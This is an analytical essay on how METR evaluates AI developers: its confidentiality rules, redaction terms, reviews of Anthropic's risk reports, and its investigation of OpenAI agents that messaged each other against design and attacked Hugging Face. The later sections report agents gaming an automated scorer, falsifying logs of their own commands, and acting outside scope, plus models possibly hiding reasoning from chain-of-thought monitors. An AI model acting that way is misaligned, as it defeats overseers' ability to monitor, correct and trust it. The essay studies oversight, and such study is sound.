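An evaluator could list the kinds of material it removed in the report itself, much like a privilege log, unless even naming the category would reveal a secret. Sato gave such a list in a comment on the GPT-5 report. Without revealing the contents, he said METR had removed details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on August 1.

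### How METR protects confidential information

A company might trust METR with an unreleased model because of METR's internal rules. METR gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's responses, and METR makes a private copy of its software for each evaluation.

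METR also trains new employees with mock questioning. Its rules cover calendar entries that might appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and bets on public prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge of the subject. Employees should avoid even confirming that METR lacks access to something, since enough of those answers would reveal what it does have access to. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

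Some of these precautions make METR's work harder to check. Only the assigned researchers can read a model's transcripts, so a colleague outside the project cannot look through them and disagree about which runs involved cheating. METR could add a reviewer to the project, but the reviewer would face the same restrictions.

The rules also say that METR's staff may comment on companies only on the basis of public information, and should say that they are doing so. Staff may report that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests, but should avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab has anything close to this level of capability", except in official communications. These limits are sensible, because a well-informed employee can reveal a secret just by sounding certain. They also mean that outsiders cannot expect METR's staff to correct a false public claim if doing so requires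 confidential information.

### Why METR accepted these terms

METR's main reason for accepting these terms is that it would otherwise learn less. It sees value in developers sharing technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and thinks it very reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental leaks. It also supports trying out the mechanics of outside evaluation before formal oversight adds friction. Sato similarly argued that the review of the GPT-5 report was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as a formal oversight document.

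METR was unusually open about how its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. This wish influenced both the silent exit and METR's relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR nevertheless stood by all its claims and conclusions.

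These admissions make METR more credible, but each choice it described favoured the companies. By METR's account, the omitted claims were weak, and leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because customers and regulators would particularly like to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best, though companies might not have joined a pilot that ranked them.

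A reader commenting under METR's announcement of the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, which donors cannot provide. It does not depend on them for money. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it refuses even donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. It says it discloses any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. As long as companies are free to turn evaluators away, an evaluator that offends one of them risks losing access to its models.

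METR later asked for better terms, proposing in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The pilot agreements already met some of these terms, but METR said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and to the public.

### Newer agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

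In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors.

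Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood Research published their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that same month. They had agreed to release only a broad summary, to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions independently, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

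Anthropic then gave METR the strongest publication rights of any engagement described here. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR cannot access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information, so it could be denied a study that Anthropic ran through its lawyers, as Capital One tried to do.

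Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started there, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is at the third level, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

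Anthropic explained that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. A leak cannot be undone, so caution is reasonable with a firm that has no record of keeping secrets. But an evaluator at the first level has to please Anthropic to gain the right to publish without its approval. Published conditions for moving up, such as a year without a leak, would reduce the evaluator's incentive to be lenient.

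OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

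Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or offhand remark, but it could also keep a true account out of the report when the only evidence is what several employees said. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

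METR's new assessment at OpenAI concerns one large reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised.

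Their criticism concerns control over access, which is separate from approval and redaction rights. An evaluator free to publish anything can still report only on the systems it was allowed to study. METR's right to choose its own questions within the training run is therefore valuable, but it does not extend to OpenAI's other runs.

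## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: judging evidence the public cannot see

METR also reviews risk assessments that a company has written about its own models. Anthropic writes a report arguing that its models pose little danger and removes confidential details before publishing it. METR reads the full text, usually asks for more evidence, and publishes its opinion of the argument and often of the redactions.

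METR built its own case in the Frontier Risk Report. A review takes less work because the company has already assembled the evidence, but the reviewer starts from the company's choice of threats and arguments. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. It released the last one alongside a separate study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In that study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

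### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for duties its safety policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. They thought the risk was very low but not negligible. They argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

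METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team and sample data from the tests behind the Claude 4 system card. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early Opus 4 snapshot. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not used training meant to silently reduce a dangerous ability in the model. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

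In one of those answers, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, so its reasoning would look innocent even if it still had them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

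METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much Opus 4's chain of thought revealed. It thought the model could be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared there, so clean transcripts were weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. It also thought the model might recognize a test without writing that down. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

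Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing. METR considered the redactions justified because publishing the details would plausibly help competitors and would do little for safety.

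METR asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the previous model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. The public learned that this estimate existed and that METR considered it relevant, but not its value. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

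The argument itself changed more. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes to it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a missing survey answer

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February 11 version and one of the March 3 version. METR recommended the February version's review to readers because it covered the report as originally received. METR expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March version, and promised another review if any other change affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what METR objected to before Anthropic made its corrections, whereas the 2025 review gave only the number of earlier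 issues.

METR's copy of the report included five passages that METR (2026) counted as non-public evidence. METR disagreed most with the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to look for harmful tendencies. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognized some of these tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone can check that evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

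METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the risk that AI could automate research, which Anthropic considered very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

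METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. METR again published a second review, of a revised version of the report.

The section contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. Judged only by the number of redactions, the section would seem more open than the 2025 pilot. Public readers would probably not have spotted the miscounted answer, because Anthropic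 had published only a summary of the survey.

### Public and private versions of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to several long sections, and METR reviewed two of them with very different access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. The review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings under their new arrangement, but METR had started the work under the old terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned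 the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

To review the section on automated research, METR had the private version of the report and a great deal of other non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

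Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than it gave METR. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

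The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers did not learn how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Marking every redaction would not have revealed this, because the difference was in the wording and could only be found by reading both versions.

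### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its larger study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. A strong enough speed-up could produce dangerous abilities suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

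METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, and internal surveys about how much AI helped each team. It also saw how much Anthropic spent running AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR.

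The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
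| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that in one year Anthropic made almost as much progress as it would have made in two at its former pace. The figure for all developers is lower, which METR suggested may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If Anthropic's earlier rate was unusually low, the ratio exaggerates how much its research has sped up. METR also warned that the index favours tasks with checkable answers. METR might instead be underestimating the change if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

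METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, though it was very unsure and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff said that AI mostly helped researchers and rarely contributed fully autonomously.

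METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed. The doubling was the view of most of the team.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Unlike the Frontier Risk Report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority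 of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

The redactions included the detailed list of data METR had seen and much of the analysis of bottlenecks. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which serves much the same purpose as a privilege log. It said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Such a table is clearly better than a single sentence about redactions, because readers can see which parts of the argument lack public support.

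In 2025 METR called Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, but this time it warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for questions this important.

### The argument from competitive harm

According to METR, Anthropic said it made the cuts to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints in full. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that showing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. He said it would also give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

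This is a better argument than trade secrecy alone. If a particular way of using AI agents doubled the pace of research, a detailed description could help every competitor do the same. Several companies would then be developing AI faster, with less time to make their models safe.

However, safety and commercial reasons both favour redaction, so outsiders cannot tell which justified a given cut. Anthropic would have wanted to keep many of these details from its rivals even if faster progress were harmless. Leading competitors may already know much of this, since they use AI in their own research. METR's public conclusions also help them somewhat by showing that a large speed-up is possible without faster growth in training compute.

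The argument for withholding evidence also gets stronger as the findings become more alarming, because the evidence that best explains how AI accelerates AI research is likely to be the most useful to anyone trying to accelerate it. A company that follows this reasoning consistently will publish less evidence as the public's reasons for wanting it grow.

Neither reason is a strong argument against showing the evidence confidentially to someone who does not compete with Anthropic. In the Capital One case, the customers' lawyers received Mandiant's report under an order that limited how they could use it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought lawmakers should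 read the full report. A second evaluator with the same access could also form its own view of the evidence without publishing any of it.

### Believing a conclusion without the evidence

Readers who trust METR's competence and honesty can infer that a team with unusual access came to believe that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This conclusion is more persuasive because METR changed its mind after seeing the data. It had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since research normally brings diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute.

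How much METR's conclusion should change a reader's mind depends on how often METR would have reached it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's research has doubled in speed, and an evaluator then announces that it has. If the evaluator would say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to 63%. If the company could select the data so that the evaluator would also say so 60% of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise only to 36%. The redactions mostly prevent readers from examining the evidence they would normally use to work out how likely an evaluator is to be wrong, though they don't make METR's judgment any worse.

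METR called the redacted evidence the most informative, but it also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence, but this uncertainty is a reason not to treat the redacted pages as conclusive.

It is also hard to tell from Anthropic's interests whether it would overstate or understate the speed-up. Rapid progress may appeal to investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. But it also had reasons to play down the speed-up, because its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down and its own policy sets warning thresholds.

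Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress had not otherwise changed. The unreleased models make that view much harder to hold. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can check part of the estimate by running the benchmarks themselves, provided the released versions are the ones METR's figures describe. But outsiders can never repeat the interviews or observe Anthropic's research as it was in autumn 2026, so the uniqueness rationale applies most strongly to METR's records of both.

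### METR and a company's auditor

Readers of METR's reviews rely on its judgment of evidence they cannot see, much as investors, who rarely see a company's invoices, rely on an auditor who has examined a sample of them and signed an opinion. METR has an advantage over an ordinary auditor because the company it reviews does not pay it. METR also explains its disagreements at length, whereas an auditor's opinion is mostly standard wording.

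But auditors follow published standards for how much checking an opinion requires. In the United States, a regulator inspects the files of firms that audit public companies, and no one does this for METR. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that experts also worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Companies generally choose their auditors too, which makes the standards and inspections more important.

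An auditor who cannot get essential records can refuse to approve the accounts, which has serious consequences for the company. METR can say that its access was limited, as it did in November, but a developer can publish its risk report anyway.

A reviewer's opinion also depends on what the company decides to show it. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed, for example, and METR might have reported a different conclusion if Anthropic had stopped answering questions a few weeks earlier. Two Anthropic researchers did much of the data collection and analysis for METR. Relying on them was sensible, because METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up, but METR had limited ways to notice if they had left something out.

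When METR announced the 2025 review, it said it had needed to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. It expected verification to become more important and acknowledged that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". The mistake about the chain of thought came to light because Anthropic investigated its own answer and reported what it found, whereas a dishonest developer could have repeated the first answer. To catch misrepresentations, METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

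The November study would have been harder to manipulate, because a dishonest company would have had to keep about 15 interviews and many kinds of internal data consistent. METR's newer agreement with Anthropic should help more, since METR staff with access to internal systems can look for evidence themselves instead of asking for it.

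## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: investigating a model that had been withdrawn

METR's reviews at Anthropic mostly dealt with what Anthropic's models might do, but in August 2026 METR investigated something OpenAI's agents had already done. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the model mainly responsible.

In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 managed to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the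 company the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI and METR agreed terms on July 29, and three investigators began work at OpenAI's San Francisco offices that evening. They were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They expected to have two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use. They could read the agents' logs only in the building, according to The Indian Express. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

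METR published the terms along with its findings on August 26. OpenAI had defined the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and almost every transcript dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that they broke into more of its own infrastructure after July 13, but the investigation covered neither.

Within that period METR could address seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any cooperation between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed. METR could not look into whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The agreement also barred METR from judging OpenAI's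 safeguards, investigation or planned repairs.

METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on how to describe each cut. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw chain of thought more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers of those passages depend on METR's interpretation of very cryptic text, and METR noted where it was unsure. OpenAI also removed figures on how much computing the agents could use and some context on how it had trained the main model. METR's redaction summary statement covers cuts like these, but not the changes of emphasis and tone that METR made after OpenAI commented on its drafts.

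### How much of the evidence METR saw

METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the first visit. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

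METR had already told OpenAI that it was willing to publish on the smaller set, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first preferred this because collecting everything would take much longer. After the second test, however, OpenAI assembled a nearly complete set with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

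METR repeated its test on 100 random messages. For 93 of them, it found the exact point at which an agent had written the message. It traced six more to agents in the set and could not trace the last one. Based on this result, agents outside the set probably wrote less than 5% of the messages. This is good evidence that METR saw most of what happened on the board that week, and METR did not have to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

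The extra transcripts also changed the findings. METR did not learn until its third visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own commands. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it did not understand how the agents had organized themselves until the last day. A report written after the two days first planned would have left out some of the most important points or gotten them wrong.

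### What another team could check from the records

Another team with the same files could repeat much of this work without running any of the models involved. It could recount the messages, redo the sampling, rebuild the timeline and read the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack. The estimate of 700 attackers came from an AI model that labelled the transcripts, so a second team could label them again and compare. The definitions used can change the results a lot. METR found that at least 20% of the agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had given around 50%.

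Hugging Face has its own records of the attack, which OpenAI does not control. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A second team could compare these records with the agents' transcripts.

The transcripts are not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, agents had falsified the record of a command. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, though METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board. The messages agents posted before July 6 no longer exist, because OpenAI replaced that system that day while dealing with an earlier security problem.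 METR saw only one transcript from that earlier period.

### What only the model could answer

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. METR could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

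This is reasonable treatment for a model that has just attacked another company, but it leaves some questions unanswered, including the one OpenAI added about whether ExploitGym contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own report also suggests this. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, which makes a task in that group about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it.

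Impossible tasks may well have caused the cheating. But an agent that cannot solve its task also tends to run for longer, which gives it more time to come across the message board. These two explanations are hard to separate using the transcripts. An experiment could test them by giving the model impossible tasks with little time and solvable tasks with a lot. The result would help companies decide whether to fix the benchmark or shorten runs to prevent a repeat.

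It is even harder to tell from transcripts whether the agents would have gone further, because transcripts record only what the agents did in the situation they faced. METR found that agents often recognized the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. An investigator with access to the model could vary the target, the instructions or the apparent chance of being caught, and measure how often agents still joined.

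Even OpenAI could not replay the incident exactly. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on shared infrastructure that it has since changed, and early chance events affected what hundreds of agents did later. For instance, a different message board appeared about five hours before the main one and attracted far fewer agents. The closest test would be to run the same model many times in a closed copy of the original setup and measure how often agents start to cooperate in this way.

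Outsiders are far from able to do that. They can test the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has safety filters that OpenAI had switched off for these exercises. They also lack the exact prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can change, and Forlini notes that OpenAI's report does not include the one its researchers used. The duplicability rationale therefore gives OpenAI almost no reason to withhold the records.

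### AI models as readers

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The three investigators could not read them in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, of which they could check only a small part.

METR reported several failures by its AI readers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested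 that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents had approved the change.

METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, since the same model had cooperated with other agents in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI readers were "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

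These problems affect some findings more than others. When an AI reader pointed to a falsified command, the investigators could check the transcript themselves, but they could not do this for things the readers missed. METR reports that no agent tried to alert a human, that between three and six briefly considered it, and that there was very little reasoning about how to deceive people. These findings depend on the readers not having missed anything, and METR knew that the readers had missed tampering by at least one agent, the one that had founded the message board.

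Having another company's model read the transcripts too would be a good check on these negative findings, because two unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistakes. To avoid sending the transcripts to a competitor, OpenAI could run an open-weight model on its own computers. METR could also insert invented incidents into some transcripts and count how many the readers found.

### Whether the investigation was independent

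The sharpest criticism of the investigation concerned its scope. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that it had covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the incident. He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. His criticism is hard to dismiss as hostile because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators.

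Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems, like AI companies, care about intellectual property. Other critics argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had chosen the period, could redact the text and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

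OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations.

The investigators answered part of the criticism in a footnote to the report. They wrote that their work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stood by their substantive claims on the questions within scope. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request.

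The critics are right that the terms stopped METR from judging OpenAI's conduct, and METR's report should not reassure anyone about the company's safeguards or repairs. It is less clear that the terms distorted what METR did report. The published version includes details that embarrass OpenAI, and the extra visits show that METR could get missing evidence by pressing for it. Still, a company that decides whether to grant a second visit has a lot of influence over the quality of the final report. If OpenAI had not invited METR back, METR could only have told readers that its evidence was incomplete.

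### METR's proposal for incident investigations

On July 28, METR had proposed a much deeper investigation. According to The Decoder, it wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least closely review them. They would establish what happened and what the agents were trying to do, look for the causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove them.

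METR's investigation at OpenAI, which began the next day, met only part of this proposal.

| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete for July 7 to 13 |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
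| Remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR had accepted that a narrower investigation could come first to give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report did this well. The later stages would be much harder for outsiders without the developer's full cooperation. Removing some training data and observing the effect requires training a model again, which normally only the developer can do. The test also has to use a similar model, and it is much less informative if the developer has not recorded what data the original model was trained on and in what order.

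In September, Anthropic published an account of four cybersecurity evaluations in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and that one case, from January, was not found by Anthropic until August. The company agreed that month to an outside investigation whose access terms would be public. That would let readers see the limits of the investigators' access before reading their conclusions.

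METR does not appear to have published findings on those incidents by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that METR's November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models was a separate project. But the employee-level access METR received in October also covers incidents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks.

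Resident investigators would have helped at OpenAI, because they could have started reading logs in July without having to negotiate terms after the event. The comparison with banks is limited, though, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank cannot tell its regulator's inspectors to leave.

### California's lawsuit

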